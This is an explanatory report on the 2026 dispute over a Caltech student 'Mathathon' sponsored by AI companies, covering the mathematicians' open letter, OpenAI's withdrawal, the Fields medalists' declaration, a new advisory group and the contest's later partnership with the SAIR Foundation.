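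Sinclair says this pressure works because young researchers depend on repeated judgments by established figures, so they learn to expect disapproval and avoid it. They decide against an experiment before anyone has to forbid it. He thinks much of what passes for professional maturity may be a habit of restraining one's own curiosity. A signatory could answer that suspicion of AI-generated work already existed and that somebody had to warn the students. Many of those who gave the warning were young themselves.

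The organizers' reply comes closest to the letter on the subject of young people. The organizers wanted to keep them hopeful and enthusiastic about mathematics at a confusing time and saw practice with AI as a way to do it, while the signatories thought these students needed protection from the event.

The charge of exploitation depends on the terms of the exchange. Students would have applied by choice, and each team would have received $20,000 in credits, more than most students could have found elsewhere. But the front page gave no terms on ownership or data, so students could not have known from it what the sponsors might get in return. Clear terms would have answered much of this objection.

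Established mathematicians, as well as beginners, worried about their careers. Juhász, a professor, writes that mathematicians, himself included, understandably fear for their jobs. He is describing AI's effect on the whole profession, so his remark is not evidence that one weekend at Caltech would have harmed participants. A worried student might have wanted fewer contests like this one, or more practice with AI tools.

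### Scooping and the $20,000

Besides their five listed concerns, the signatories made two objections in the body of the open letter. One was that mathematicians working on the same problem as a Mathathon team might be scooped and have to drop their projects abruptly, and whatever their own approach would have added could be lost.

A student team would seldom have known that someone else was close to solving the same problem, so most collisions would have been accidental, but they might still have been common. The summer's AI results often combined ideas from recent papers, as the non-sofic group result did. If a model can solve a problem in a weekend, most of the ideas it needs have probably already been published, and specialists are likely to be close to solving it too.

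The signatories also seemed to assume that mathematicians reliably refrain from scooping each other, which Juhász doubts. He writes that the history of mathematics is full of disputes over scooping, and that he thinks twice before discussing unfinished work with anyone. Sometimes a listener takes the idea deliberately, which he calls unacceptable. Other times the listener forgets the conversation and later "rediscovers" the idea in good faith. Juhász compares this to a model that has the conversation in its training data, though he does not claim this happened with Navier–Stokes. He does not excuse OpenAI's alleged conduct, but he argues that competition is a separate issue from the handling of credit and confidences. The Mathathon would have increased competition, but its plan did not involve using ideas shared in confidence.

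Finishing second harms a mathematician's career more than it harms the mathematics. A different proof of a known theorem can still teach people something, but its author loses the credit for being first. Sinclair uses "competitive mathematics" to mean the system in which a research paper both advances knowledge and establishes its author's standing. He thinks AI may have pushed this system to the breaking point, and he would not be entirely sorry to see it go. Its end would be easier to accept for someone with a permanent position than for a postdoc whose next job depends on a paper.

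The letter's other objection was that the credits were a sign of "worrying financial inequities." The signatories wrote that no reasonable future has every research mathematician receiving $20,000 in AI credits to prove a result. Their figure is correct, and at that rate a single attempt each for 10,000 mathematicians would cost $200 million.

Proving a result may not cost as much as $20,000. OpenAI said that finding its ten August results cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 each. That figure excludes any failed attempts on other problems, so a mathematician would have to budget more, but it suggests that the Mathathon's allowance was generous. The credits would also have reduced inequity by giving students, for a weekend, a small part of the power that only the AI companies could afford in September for searches on the scale of the Navier–Stokes effort. The signatories were right that this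 access would have ended when the donations did.

### The wider case for letting people use AI

Sinclair and Juhász both posted in October on Proofs and Prompts, the blog that had published the letter and the reply. They wrote about AI and mathematics in general, and neither bases his argument on the Mathathon, but their posts defend the organizers' aims more fully than the reported parts of the organizers' own reply do.

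Sinclair considers free inquiry good in itself. In his view, a person may play with a question for a few minutes, test a silly example or consult a model, then lose interest, all without anyone's permission. The inquiry doesn't have to lead to a discovery or build character. Beginners have this freedom as fully as experts do, because people become competent by using it. He considers expert judgment a reason to pay attention, especially for someone who can't yet assess an argument alone, but he says that even a long list of distinguished names doesn't give experts authority over what other people think about.

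That last remark could apply to many of that autumn's statements on AI. In the case of the Mathathon, it supports the students who wanted to spend a weekend on open problems with a model much more than it supports the sponsors. Sinclair writes that a technology company cannot grant the freedom to inquire any more than mathematicians can grant it as a reward for good behavior. He also accuses professional mathematicians of counting every possible loss from change while treating the losses under the present system as facts of nature. The signatories did list only the harms of holding the event. They did not mention students who might have enjoyed it, or who have no adviser and no other access to frontier models.

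Juhász bases his argument on public benefit. Some mathematicians want to keep certain problems away from AI, or ban AI-assisted mathematics altogether, so that people can keep learning through slow, contemplative work. He compares this to hypothetical cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but decline because they value the experience of running experiments. He argues that if the problems mathematicians study have no value to the public, it is unclear why the public should pay for the work, and if they do have value, it is wrong to delay the solutions. He believes they do have value, and notes that dynamics and partial differential equations have both been used in cancer research.

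The comparison with a cure is weak in one respect, because a cure helps patients who don't know how it works, and people die when it is delayed. A theorem in pure mathematics usually helps nobody until people understand it well enough to use it, which may take years however quickly the proof arrives. If AI-generated proofs wear out the people who explain mathematics, the public could benefit less even as the number of theorems grows. Juhász accepts that sustaining the mathematical community and educating students are important questions, but he separates them from whether anyone may deliberately block a route to a discovery.

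He also answers people who see mathematics as closer to art than to science. If so, he writes, it should enrich society as a whole, and he doesn't see why the public should prefer a purely human solution. He adds that people can still value a human proof as they value a handmade object. Others fear that a field loses its direction when someone solves its main problem. He replies that most solutions lead to deeper questions, and that this will now happen faster.

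The open letter's signatories had asked a group of students to call off a single sponsored contest, not for a ban on AI or for protected problems. A mathematician could agree with everything Juhász wrote and still think that a 40-hour contest with a hundred teams and no rules on publication was a bad way to use the technology. Sinclair's argument is harder for the signatories to dismiss, because he defends people who try things badly. But he was defending private curiosity, and the Mathathon had prizes, corporate sponsors and a plan to present its results to mathematicians for checking.

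## Why did OpenAI withdraw, and what did Anthropic and the other sponsors do?

Dan Roberts, an OpenAI research lead, announced on X on September 10 that the company would no longer sponsor the Mathathon, citing concern among mathematicians. Anthropic remained listed as a sponsor on the contest's website and has given no known public explanation.

### September 8 to 12, day by day

On Tuesday, September 8, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof and spent much of the day answering questions about credit for it. According to Axios, its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted on X that rumors of a breakthrough by Anthropic's models had prompted the effort, adding, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The two companies were therefore competing to prove theorems while both were supplying the Mathathon's credits.

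The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* appeared on Wednesday, according to 凤凰网. Its signatories addressed their demand to the organizers and did not ask Anthropic or OpenAI to withdraw.

On Thursday, September 10, the blog Proofs and Prompts published the letter and the organizers' reply, and Roberts posted his announcement. The order is unclear, so the organizers may have written their reply before they knew they were losing a sponsor.

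On Friday, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration against the AI companies' conduct. That evening, McKay reported for Gizmodo that Anthropic was the only top sponsor left on the Mathathon's site. By Saturday, September 12, the open letter reportedly had 771 signatories, and the Chinese business press had covered the medalists' declaration.

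### What OpenAI gave as its reason

Roberts began his post by recognizing that "the rapid progress of AI in mathematics is disruptive." He wrote that OpenAI wanted to engage more with mathematicians on how to integrate the technology and communicate its effects. He said OpenAI decided to withdraw "after considering concerns raised by members of the mathematics community."

Roberts gives no other reason in the passage that McKay quotes. He does not say there which concerns he means or whether OpenAI agreed with them, and he does not mention the open letter or Navier–Stokes. He wrote as "we", so he was speaking for the company, but OpenAI did not add to his post when Business Insider asked for comment.

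The open letter is the most obvious source of the concerns. It had come out a day earlier, it was about this event, and hundreds of mathematicians were signing it. Gizmodo's subheading links the letter to the withdrawal, which it places "after" mathematicians criticized the company's "destructive impacts". However, the signatories had used that phrase about the Mathathon, not OpenAI. Some of them had also objected privately before the letter, and OpenAI may have heard those objections too.

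The letter's signatories criticized both companies in the same terms, so their criticism alone does not explain why only OpenAI left. The most visible difference between the companies that week was the Navier–Stokes dispute, in which OpenAI was accused and an Anthropic mathematician was among those whose work was at issue. The signatories' charge of research misconduct also rested on an article about OpenAI's August results. It is reasonable to infer from the timing that OpenAI had more to lose from a second quarrel with mathematicians, but the companies may have differed in ways that outsiders can't see, such as the terms of their agreements with the students.

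It is also not known whether OpenAI told the organizers before Roberts posted. They stopped listing the company as a top sponsor on the site by Friday evening, within about a day of the post, which they could have done with or without advance notice.

Withdrawing did not slow OpenAI's own work on open problems. On September 21, the company reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics. It had begun training that model on August 28. If each of the Mathathon's hundred teams had claimed one proof, the contest would have given mathematicians fewer results to check than this one model did. OpenAI's withdrawal therefore did little for mathematicians who worried mainly about the burden of checking.

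### What the withdrawal cost the event

If OpenAI and Anthropic were each providing half of the $2 million in credits, OpenAI's exit removed $1 million and cut each team's credits from $20,000 to $10,000. The companies' actual shares are unclear.

Losing $10,000 per team would have returned the contest to roughly its September 1 budget, which was still five times what OpenAI said it had spent to find all ten of its August results. The teams would have had fewer attempts and shorter searches, but the basic plan would have remained workable.

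OpenAI's withdrawal would have changed the choice of models more. Anthropic was now the only leading frontier model developer among the known supporters, so teams would have depended mostly on Claude unless they paid for other models. The contest between Claude and ChatGPT that the signatories had objected to was less likely, but Anthropic stood to get most of the publicity from any success.

The organizers appear to have kept to their plan at first. The day after the withdrawal, McKay still reported that the first round would start on October 30 and that each team would have a $20,000 allowance. The organizers did not immediately answer his request for comment. They are not known to have said that week whether they had found other money to replace OpenAI's share or had not yet changed the figure.

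### Anthropic and the other supporters

Anthropic had headed the list of supporters since at least September 1 and still did on September 11. According to McKay, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered Business Insider. Anthropic has made no known statement responding to the letter, defending its sponsorship or commenting on OpenAI's exit.

Anthropic's presence on the site is weak evidence of what it had decided. The company may have considered the objections and chosen to stay, or still have been deciding when McKay looked. Its silence also left students without answers to questions the letter had made more pressing, such as whether Anthropic could announce a team's result as an achievement of Claude.

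Even less is known about the smaller supporters. McKay's remark concerned only the top sponsors, so it doesn't show whether DARPA's expMath program, 8VC or any of the others had left. DARPA, a military research agency that funds AI for pure mathematics, had an obvious interest in the dispute, but expMath is not known to have made a public statement about it. The Silicon Valley investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were not among the ten supporters of September 1, and neither is known to have commented on the contest.

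### The Fields medalists' declaration

The public criticism that Roberts was answering came before the declaration of September 11. Tao (2026) wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the declaration grew out of discussions among the 25 medalists "over the last week". Those discussions would have begun around September 4, several days before the open letter appeared. The medalists thought the matter urgent, so they skipped a wider consultation and invited others to sign afterwards.

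They accepted that AI models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark, a standard test for ranking models. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the declaration, explains the reasoning. A famous open problem serves as a landmark because solving one has usually required a new method or concept. Other mathematicians then discuss and simplify the argument, sometimes for decades, until graduate students, and eventually undergraduates, can learn it from a textbook. The medalists called solving problems a tool and a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

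The number of problems a company's models have solved can become a poor proxy once companies compete on it, because they then have a reason to produce answers quickly and much less reason to do the slow work that used to follow. The medalists warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts might destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. They also wrote that hurried announcements had left too little time to cite earlier work, and that this had led to serious problems of attribution and plagiarism.

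The medalists were also worried about students. An adviser gives a student a problem mainly to develop the student's research abilities, and an answer from a model doesn't serve that purpose. This concern applies to the Mathathon, where teams would have handed much of the solving to models. But the teams would also have had to explain the results to mathematicians, which is closer to the medalists' idea of mathematics than a company's announcement on social media.

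Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections "will not age well." In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their idea of what counts as understanding and even as a valid proof. His best example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He writes that it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI system's output, and that this need not be a fault.

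The example only partly supports his argument. Mathematicians built the classification over decades and understood the parts they wrote. With an AI-generated proof, they have to start from a finished text that none of them wrote. Nguyen is right that they can do this, as they did with the six-sphere, but the medalists were complaining about how many such texts were arriving and how little help came with them.

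The declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week, about nine times the open letter's reported total on September 12. Both texts raise concerns about credit, haste and the training of young people, and Peter Scholze signed both. But Tao does not mention the Mathathon in his account of how the declaration came about, and Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, presents the declaration in the context of AI's solution of a major open problem. McKay reported the declaration and the withdrawal in the same article as parts of one feud. The documented connection is limited to shared concerns, at least one shared signatory and timing.

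### The advisory group

Ten days after the declaration, on September 21, nine mathematicians announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research center in Princeton, hosts it. The members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Wood had criticized the missing credit in OpenAI's unit distance proof that spring.

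OpenAI had first approached some of the advisory group's members about setting up an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they formed an independent group instead and invited the others, according to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group aims to advise AI companies on their dealings with mathematicians and mathematical research, including how to present and release results. Its members take no payment and promise to publish their recommendations. Wood told The Harvard Crimson that the group would advise any AI company that needed it (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026).

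The group's first task was to advise OpenAI alone on how to coordinate the release of the company's hundred-odd solved problems. The group has no power over what a company decides. OpenAI also wrote that the members would not be responsible for advising it on how to pace its internal progress in mathematics, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported.

Hairer (2026) gives the fullest account of the group's independence in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. He writes that only the nine members take part in its conversations, and that they have signed nothing restricting what they may say publicly, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements. The institute provides technical, legal and communications support. He concedes that the nine are not a representative sample of mathematicians, that companies can ignore their advice, and that it would be naïve to expect the companies not to use it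 for publicity.

He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about "abject levels of scholarship" if they refused to answer when a company asked how to do better. He also thought a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as out-of-touch luddites. Jérôme Buzzi, another mathematician, replied under the post that the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet scholarly standards if they had been at all interested. Buzzi thought mathematicians would do better to organize themselves.

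Buzzi's objection is strong where OpenAI already knew what good practice required. Citing the papers a proof draws on is an established standard, and OpenAI had mathematicians on its staff. Advice was more useful on the question OpenAI brought to the group, since nobody had ever had to release more than a hundred significant results at once. Publishing the recommendations would at least let other mathematicians compare them with what OpenAI then did.

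The members disagreed about the declaration. Gowers had published a post explaining why he did not sign it, while Hairer describes it as a text that "we" concluded. InternetUA's report that De Lellis was the only member who signed is therefore wrong.

Hairer traces the group's origin to OpenAI's response to the medalists' declaration, while OpenAI begins its account with the pace of its model's progress and internal discussions about how to inform mathematicians. The headline of Europa Press' *OpenAI se apoya en un grupo de matemáticos de élite* (2026) connects the group with the Millennium problem controversy. None of the three accounts traces the group to the Mathathon. Learning Curve lists the announcement among the links for its episode on the contest, as part of the wider story.

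Roberts had promised on September 10 that OpenAI would engage more with mathematicians on communicating the effects of AI, and eleven days later the company was working with a group on nearly the same subject. This similarity makes it plausible that OpenAI withdrew and approached the group's members because of the same change of policy, but neither OpenAI nor the group is known to have linked the two. The group's remit could also cover corporate sponsorship of student contests, although its members started with the release of OpenAI's own results.

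## What did students and mathematicians at Caltech say about it?

The dispute began among students at Caltech and later reached OpenAI. Many of the Mathathon's organizers were Caltech undergraduates, and eight of the first ten people to sign the open letter were Caltech PhD students. Local coverage focused on the students, such as LAist's *Caltech students organized a ‘Mathathon’ sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), written by the education news outlet EdSource.

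### Undergraduates and PhD students

The PhD students signed a letter calling the event harmful to young mathematicians. In a reply relayed by 凤凰网, the organizers said that modern tools can spark young people's interest in mathematics. Both texts were joint statements, so the groups' positions are clearer than any individual's views.

Their situations may explain some of this. A PhD student often spends years on one problem and needs the result to get a job, so a team that solves it in a weekend can seriously harm that student. Most undergraduates have no such project, but they still have to decide whether to become mathematicians, which fits the organizers' concern with keeping up hope at a confusing time.

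Caltech undergraduates could sign the letter. None of the first 35 signatories identified themselves as Caltech undergraduates, but those 35 are less than a twentieth of the reported total. Some of the contest's organizers may not have been undergraduates. This evidence doesn't show that Caltech's undergraduates supported the contest and its PhD students opposed it.

Antoine Song, the only Caltech professor among the early signatories, signed twelfth, after the eight PhD students. The signatories asked the organizers to cancel the event, but did not ask Caltech's administration to forbid it or deny the students a venue.

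The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* faults the event for offering no "opportunity for fruitful scientific collaboration." It does not ask anyone to stop using AI, so a Caltech student could have used Claude every day and still signed it. The text does not show how many signatories used AI tools, or whether some would have opposed any contest with AI.

### Tasmin Chu and the Summer of Math

Tasmin Chu, a PhD student in mathematics, was the first to sign the letter, though that doesn't mean she wrote it. She had recently thought a good deal about how beginners learn mathematics as director of Caltech's first Summer of Math, a free program that brought 15 students about to enter tenth grade to campus for two weeks in June. They came from 11 local high schools, and Caltech aimed its outreach at schools with many lower-income families.

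Omer Tamuz, a professor of economics and mathematics who helped found the program, told Tran in *Summer of Math Shows Local High Schoolers How to Think Like Mathematicians* that real mathematics is about "how to solve problems yourself" rather than regurgitating another person's solution. Chu, who spent two terms preparing the program, described doing mathematics as "a private mental experience in lots of ways" and credited the students with the program's success: "The kids really did everything by just showing up and trying."

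Applicants had to solve three riddles. One asked them to place four points in a plane so that the six distances between pairs take only two values. A square works, because its four sides have one length and its two diagonals another. So does an equilateral triangle with a point at its center. Applicants had to find at least one of the four remaining arrangements and explain their reasoning on a handwritten page. The riddle is related to Erdős's unit distance problem, which also concerns repeated distances between points in a plane. The Mathathon's organizers listed that problem first among AI's recent successes.

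A model could answer the riddle at once, but the answer would be of no use to Chu's program because the riddle was meant to show how an applicant thinks. The same applies to part of the Mathathon. A team that received a complete proof from Claude could have practiced reading and explaining it, but would have missed the experience Tamuz described.

Parts of Chu's program were faster and more collaborative, however. Matthew Gherman, who taught in it, stressed that "math is collaborative". In the contest that ended the program, groups of three or four students solved problems and presented their solutions to Chu and two undergraduate teaching assistants, who scored them on accuracy, clarity and creativity. A lightning round broke the tie for first place.

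The Mathathon's plan also included teams, a deadline and an oral presentation before judges. But Chu and her assistants could judge accuracy on the spot, because they had four or five teams and problems that people knew how to solve, even if one of the program's puzzles had taken the instructors an hour. At the Mathathon, a hundred teams would have brought claims that nobody had checked before.

Tran's article is about teenagers and does not mention AI, so it can't explain why Chu signed. It does show that she was not opposed to competitions as such, and that she and the organizers both wanted young people to become more enthusiastic about mathematics. One participant wrote afterwards, "I'm actually more interested in math." That is encouraging, but the student had applied to spend two weeks of the summer on mathematics and so was probably already interested in it.

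### AI was already in the department

Caltech's mathematicians had been discussing AI well before the contest. On May 28, eight days after OpenAI's unit distance result, the mathematics department held an informal 90-minute lunchtime discussion led by Dongmin (Merrick) Hua, a graduate student. The notice for Caltech's *AI and Math Discussion* (2026) described its subject as "what the progress of AI capabilities in math means for our future." The Mathathon's organizers later asked a similar question about what role mathematicians would have.

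The American Institute of Mathematics (AIM), a research institute based at Caltech and supported by the National Science Foundation, had held a larger event, a four-day workshop on AI and number theory (the study of whole numbers). Forty academic mathematicians and representatives of AI companies took part, according to Caltech's *Mathematicians Gather to Focus on AI*. They included people from Anthropic, which later sponsored the Mathathon, and from Harmonic, which develops AI for mathematics. Alex Meiburg, a research engineer at Harmonic, was one of the five organizers.

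On the first afternoon, the participants listed benchmark problems they wanted AI to attempt. Number theorists had failed for generations to solve some of them, and others were interesting questions that would take some effort. AIM publishes such lists on its website for anyone to use.

The Fields medalists later objected to companies using open problems as benchmarks. At the workshop, number theorists chose the problems themselves and then discussed them in small groups, so they kept some control over what the models would try and why. The Mathathon's organizers could have used a similar list to show teams which problems specialists were happy for models to attempt.

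The participants' experience also bears on whether students can learn much by experimenting with AI. Andy Booker of the University of Bristol described using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to find an approach to a central problem in number theory. Meiburg said that AI speeds up the experimental part of mathematics because it can write a program in half an hour that might take a mathematician a couple of weeks. His employer has an interest in that conclusion, but Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, another organizer, agreed that AI would speed up discovery. Rubinstein found the best models very good at suggesting approaches and connecting methods from different areas.

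If Booker and Rubinstein are right, a weekend of trying out ideas with a model could teach students something even if they proved nothing. But Booker and Rubinstein are professors who can tell a promising suggestion from a useless one. The open letter's signatories doubted that undergraduates could do this, and the workshop offers no evidence on whether they can.

Michele Tarquini, a graduate student in physics, came to the workshop convinced that AI had great unexplored potential in mathematics and theoretical physics. But he warned that progress on hard problems is neither immediate nor easy, and that it takes time to find the right tool and to see whether an approach is useful. OpenAI's results in August and September came faster than his warning would suggest, but his advice was still sensible for a student team with a new problem and 40 hours to work on it.

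### Working with AI companies

Among Caltech's faculty, Song and Sergei Gukov differed most clearly. Song signed the letter, while Gukov, a professor of theoretical physics and mathematics and AIM's executive director, said he was "grateful and excited" to see Anthropic and Harmonic at the workshop and hoped for "lasting collaborations" with such companies. The letter's signatories thought that events like the Mathathon gave the companies leverage over mathematics.

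These positions are compatible in principle. Gukov was speaking about a research workshop, before the Mathathon became controversial. Companies have less influence when they send researchers to a meeting where mathematicians set the questions than when their credits make a contest possible, so one could welcome the first arrangement and reject the second. Gukov's comments do not show what he thought of the students' plan.

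The Caltech mathematicians who worked on AI overlapped somewhat with those who taught people to solve problems by hand. AIM, which invited Anthropic to its workshop, also advised Chu's Summer of Math on outreach and recruiting students.

Caltech continued to invest in AI for mathematics after the letter. On October 7, two days before the Mathathon's original starting date, Caltech (2026) announced a platform it was building with AIM, "with Mathematicians for Mathematicians". The platform is meant to help mathematicians bring together and carry out their work, while keeping sight of "the more human aspects of the mathematical process." This goal differs from solving an open problem in a weekend. A tool that helps people organize and connect existing work might ease the burden of explanation that the signatories complained about.

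The announcement came four weeks after the open letter, but a platform of this kind probably takes longer to plan, so the timing is poor evidence that Caltech was responding to the dispute. The announcement is evidence that the institute supported the use of AI in mathematics, but it could do so without supporting the Mathathon.

Learning Curve devoted an episode to the contest in November, and its summary cites experts who expect similar disputes in other fields of science and engineering. Theoretical physics, where Tarquini saw so much potential, is a likely candidate because, as in pure mathematics, a model can produce a complete argument without a laboratory, and other people then have to check whether it is right. A weekend contest in experimental biology would cause fewer such disputes, because the teams would still have to do the experiments.

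## What happened to the event after OpenAI withdrew?

The organizers found a new partner, the SAIR Foundation, and the contest became the Caltech x SAIR Mathathon. As of early December 2026, no record of this version taking place had turned up, so no winners or results are known. On October 6, OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of open problems, which left much less for a weekend theorem-proving contest to contribute.

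### From protest to partnership

On September 11, the day after OpenAI withdrew, the contest still had its old name and was scheduled to start on October 30. On October 22, Kakaes's Quanta Magazine column carried the headline "In Caltech 'Mathathon' saga, AI early adopters and critics find common ground." By late November, the contest had a page on SAIR's competition site, and Learning Curve linked to it under the new name.

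In September the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* said that its signatories had suggested other ways to run the event "to unsatisfactory effect". Six weeks later, at least some critics had agreed on something with people who welcomed AI. This was less than a settlement, because the letter had hundreds of signatories and no named author, and a few critics could reach an understanding without committing the rest.

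It is unclear from the headline who brought the two sides together or on what terms. SAIR would have been a suitable go-between because it had run AI contests and one of its founders, Terence Tao, was among the most prominent critics of how AI companies treat open problems. But SAIR may have joined only after the two sides had talked, and Tao's position there does not show that he took part.

### The SAIR Foundation's first competition

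SAIR calls Tao its co-founder in an announcement that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Terence Tao Announces the 1st SAIR competition*. He also sits on its board, and he launched that competition in March with his collaborator Damek Davis. SAIR supplied the computing and technical support. So when Tao criticized the companies in September, he was not objecting to AI in mathematics or to contests that use it.

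He explains the design in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The competition grew out of his Equational Theories Project, which began in 2024 and settled more than 22 million true-or-false questions in universal algebra, the study of operations and the equations they satisfy. In one of these questions, an operation ∘ combines any two elements of a set into one, and for every x, y, z and w

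x ∘ (y ∘ z) = (z ∘ w) ∘ w.

Must it also be true that x ∘ (y ∘ x) = (x ∘ y) ∘ z?

The first equation does not imply the second, because the following operation satisfies the first but not the second. Take five elements, 0, a, b, p and q, and let a ∘ b = p and p ∘ a = q, with every other product equal to 0. A product is then nonzero only if its second factor is a or b. No product equals a or b, so the left side of the first equation is always 0. The right side could be nonzero only if z ∘ w were a, or if z ∘ w were p and w were a. But z ∘ w is never a, and it is p only when w is b, so the right side is always 0 too. The second equation fails for x = a, y = b and z = a, because its left side is 0 and its right side is p ∘ a = q.

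According to SAIR's announcement, frontier models get about 95% of such questions right, while cheap open-source models do no better than chance. Contestants had to write a "cheat sheet" of at most 10 kilobytes that would help a cheap model do better. Early attempts had raised the success rate to between 55% and 60%. Contestants could practice on 1,200 public problems, including 200 chosen to be hard to solve with obvious strategies, and SAIR then tested the entries on private problems. The best thousand entries were to advance to a second stage, in which contestants had to produce Lean proofs or disproofs with the help of modest models.

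Several objections to the Mathathon would not apply to this competition. Its questions already had answers, so nobody could be scooped, and a computer could score the entries without taking up specialists' time. Contestants had to condense a large body of results into a short cheat sheet, which is closer to explaining mathematics than to collecting new theorems. A high score did not guarantee that people would learn anything from the cheat sheet, although Tao hoped the winning entries would capture the most productive techniques.

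Tao was also interested in a wider group of participants. He has long believed that many mathematically minded people can work together on problems less deep than those professionals usually choose, and that AI is better suited to these problems than to deeper ones. The Mathathon's organizers also wanted to bring in many young people, but they directed them to open problems in general. Tao wrote in March that SAIR's next challenges would be more cooperative than the first. If SAIR made the Mathathon more cooperative too, that would answer the signatories' complaint that the event offered no real scientific collaboration.

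SAIR also has a direct connection with Caltech, where it co-organized a day of talks and panels with the Merkin Center for Pure and Applied Mathematics, according to Caltech's *Science x AI Summit 2026* (2026). The summit was for scientists, AI builders, industry and investors, so SAIR was a partner willing to involve business.

### Which changes answered the open letter?

The organizers had already revised their plan by September 11. The table compares the Caltech Mathathon site as it appeared on September 1 with what the letter's signatories and the press reported between September 9 and 11. It also shows which of the letter's concerns each change affected.

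| | Plan on September 1 | Plan by September 11 | Effect on the letter's concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 9–11 | First round from October 30 | None |
| Duration | 40 hours | 40 hours, then six months for the best teams | Gives those teams time to understand their results |
| Problems | Open problems, with no list | Open problems, with a shared question about responsible use of AI | Partly answers the concern about misinformation |
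| Tools and credits | Frontier models and over $1 million in credits | $20,000 in credits per team, for a total of $2 million before OpenAI left | Leaves corporate influence in place |
| Sponsors | Anthropic and nine other supporters | Anthropic as the only top sponsor | Ends the rivalry between two sponsors but increases dependence on one |
| Judging | Oral defense before mathematicians | No reported change | Leaves most checking to other people |
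| Publication | No rule on the front page | No requirement to post on arXiv | Leaves the concern about slop mathematics |
| Prizes | One round at the event and one after verification | More credits for teams in the second round | Gives the best teams a reason to correct their work |

These changes did little to address the fifth concern, that taking part might damage a young mathematician's reputation. OpenAI had withdrawn, but Anthropic, the other company the signatories had warned about, remained.

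The partnership with SAIR could have helped more. A student could list a SAIR competition on a CV with less risk than a contest known mainly for its AI sponsors, especially since Tao had signed the Fields medalists' declaration. SAIR's experience with Lean could also have made checking easier. The new version's name and its place on SAIR's site don't show whether it used Lean or kept the 40 hours, the credits and the two rounds of prizes.

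SAIR's other plans suggest what terms it considers fair. SAIR Foundation's *Building Open Models for the Mathematical Community* invites mathematicians to help build and govern AI models that anyone can inspect and run. SAIR promises to train on users' data only with their explicit consent, and it wants contributors to agree on ownership and credit from the outset. Researchers would keep the rights to any independent work they shared. The original Mathathon's front page had no such terms, so adopting them would have partly addressed the concerns about corporate influence and the treatment of students.

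These promises concern a modeling project, however, and a contest that relied on Claude would also have been subject to Anthropic's terms. SAIR also plans to accept computing power and other resources from industry partners, provided that the research community stays independent. Signatories who objected to how companies had behaved could accept this more easily than those who objected to any dependence on corporate money.

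The first uses SAIR has in mind for its models are also more modest than solving an open problem. They include understanding difficult arguments, checking references, exploring examples and formalizing proofs. Mathematicians had complained that AI companies left this work to them, and students could do some of it in a weekend.

### Did the contest take place?

There is no known report of teams meeting at Caltech on October 30 or any later weekend, list of teams or problems, or announcement of a postponement or cancellation. The contest may have been moved to a later date or held without publicity.

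The event may have taken place unnoticed, but this is not very likely. The original plan had drawn international coverage, and a hundred teams with claimed proofs would probably have left some trace in preprints or on social media. A much smaller event, or one without a publication rule, could have escaped notice more easily, particularly in a month when mathematicians had hundreds of other AI results to look at.

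The best later evidence is the Learning Curve podcast episode, whose notes cite a newspaper article from November 20. According to its summary, "the fate of a weekend-long student math competition" could affect the future of scientific innovation. That wording fits a contest whose future was still undecided, but podcast summaries often use dramatic language. The notes link to the contest's website but not to any results.

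Even if the first round had begun on October 30 under the September plan, the selected teams would have worked until about the end of April 2027, so nobody could have won a second-round prize by December.

### The October 6 release

On October 6, three days before the Mathathon was originally due to start, OpenAI released 377 results. Kakaes writes that almost all of them came from a simple prompt to an AI model. Fifteen days earlier, the company had mentioned more than a hundred solved problems.

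The list included two different proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros of the zeta function, which control how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line in the middle of a strip. The weaker version only requires the zeros to stay some fixed distance from the strip's edges. The mathematician Tim Santens, who contributed first impressions to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered this result "complete science fiction."

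Xiaolei Wu was on a national holiday in China when colleagues began sending him the list. He found that it covered almost all the major open problems in his part of group theory. One was whether Thompson's group F, a much-studied infinite group, is amenable. Roughly, a group is amenable if one can take consistent averages over the whole group. OpenAI's model had shown that F isn't. Wu had tried the problem many times with ChatGPT, and he supposed he had failed because he lacked the newest model or enough tokens.

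Wu knew the subject far better than most students would, so if he could not get the answer from a public model, a team with $20,000 in credits might not have managed it either. Even a simple prompt can depend on an unreleased model and expensive computing. The Mathathon's teams would have been trying to do by hand, with weaker tools, what OpenAI could already do in bulk.

Two early signatories of the open letter drew different conclusions from the release. Roman Sauer, the thirteenth to sign, recognized one of his own techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in changing systems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and argued that mathematicians should greatly expand their idea of what a mathematician does and must not retreat to whatever still seems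 uniquely human.

Henry Wilton thought OpenAI could hardly have found a better way to destroy the mathematical community if it had wanted to. After glancing at the papers, he said their quality seemed to vary wildly, and he expected that checking and digesting them would take months. He also objected that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems or how often its attempts failed.

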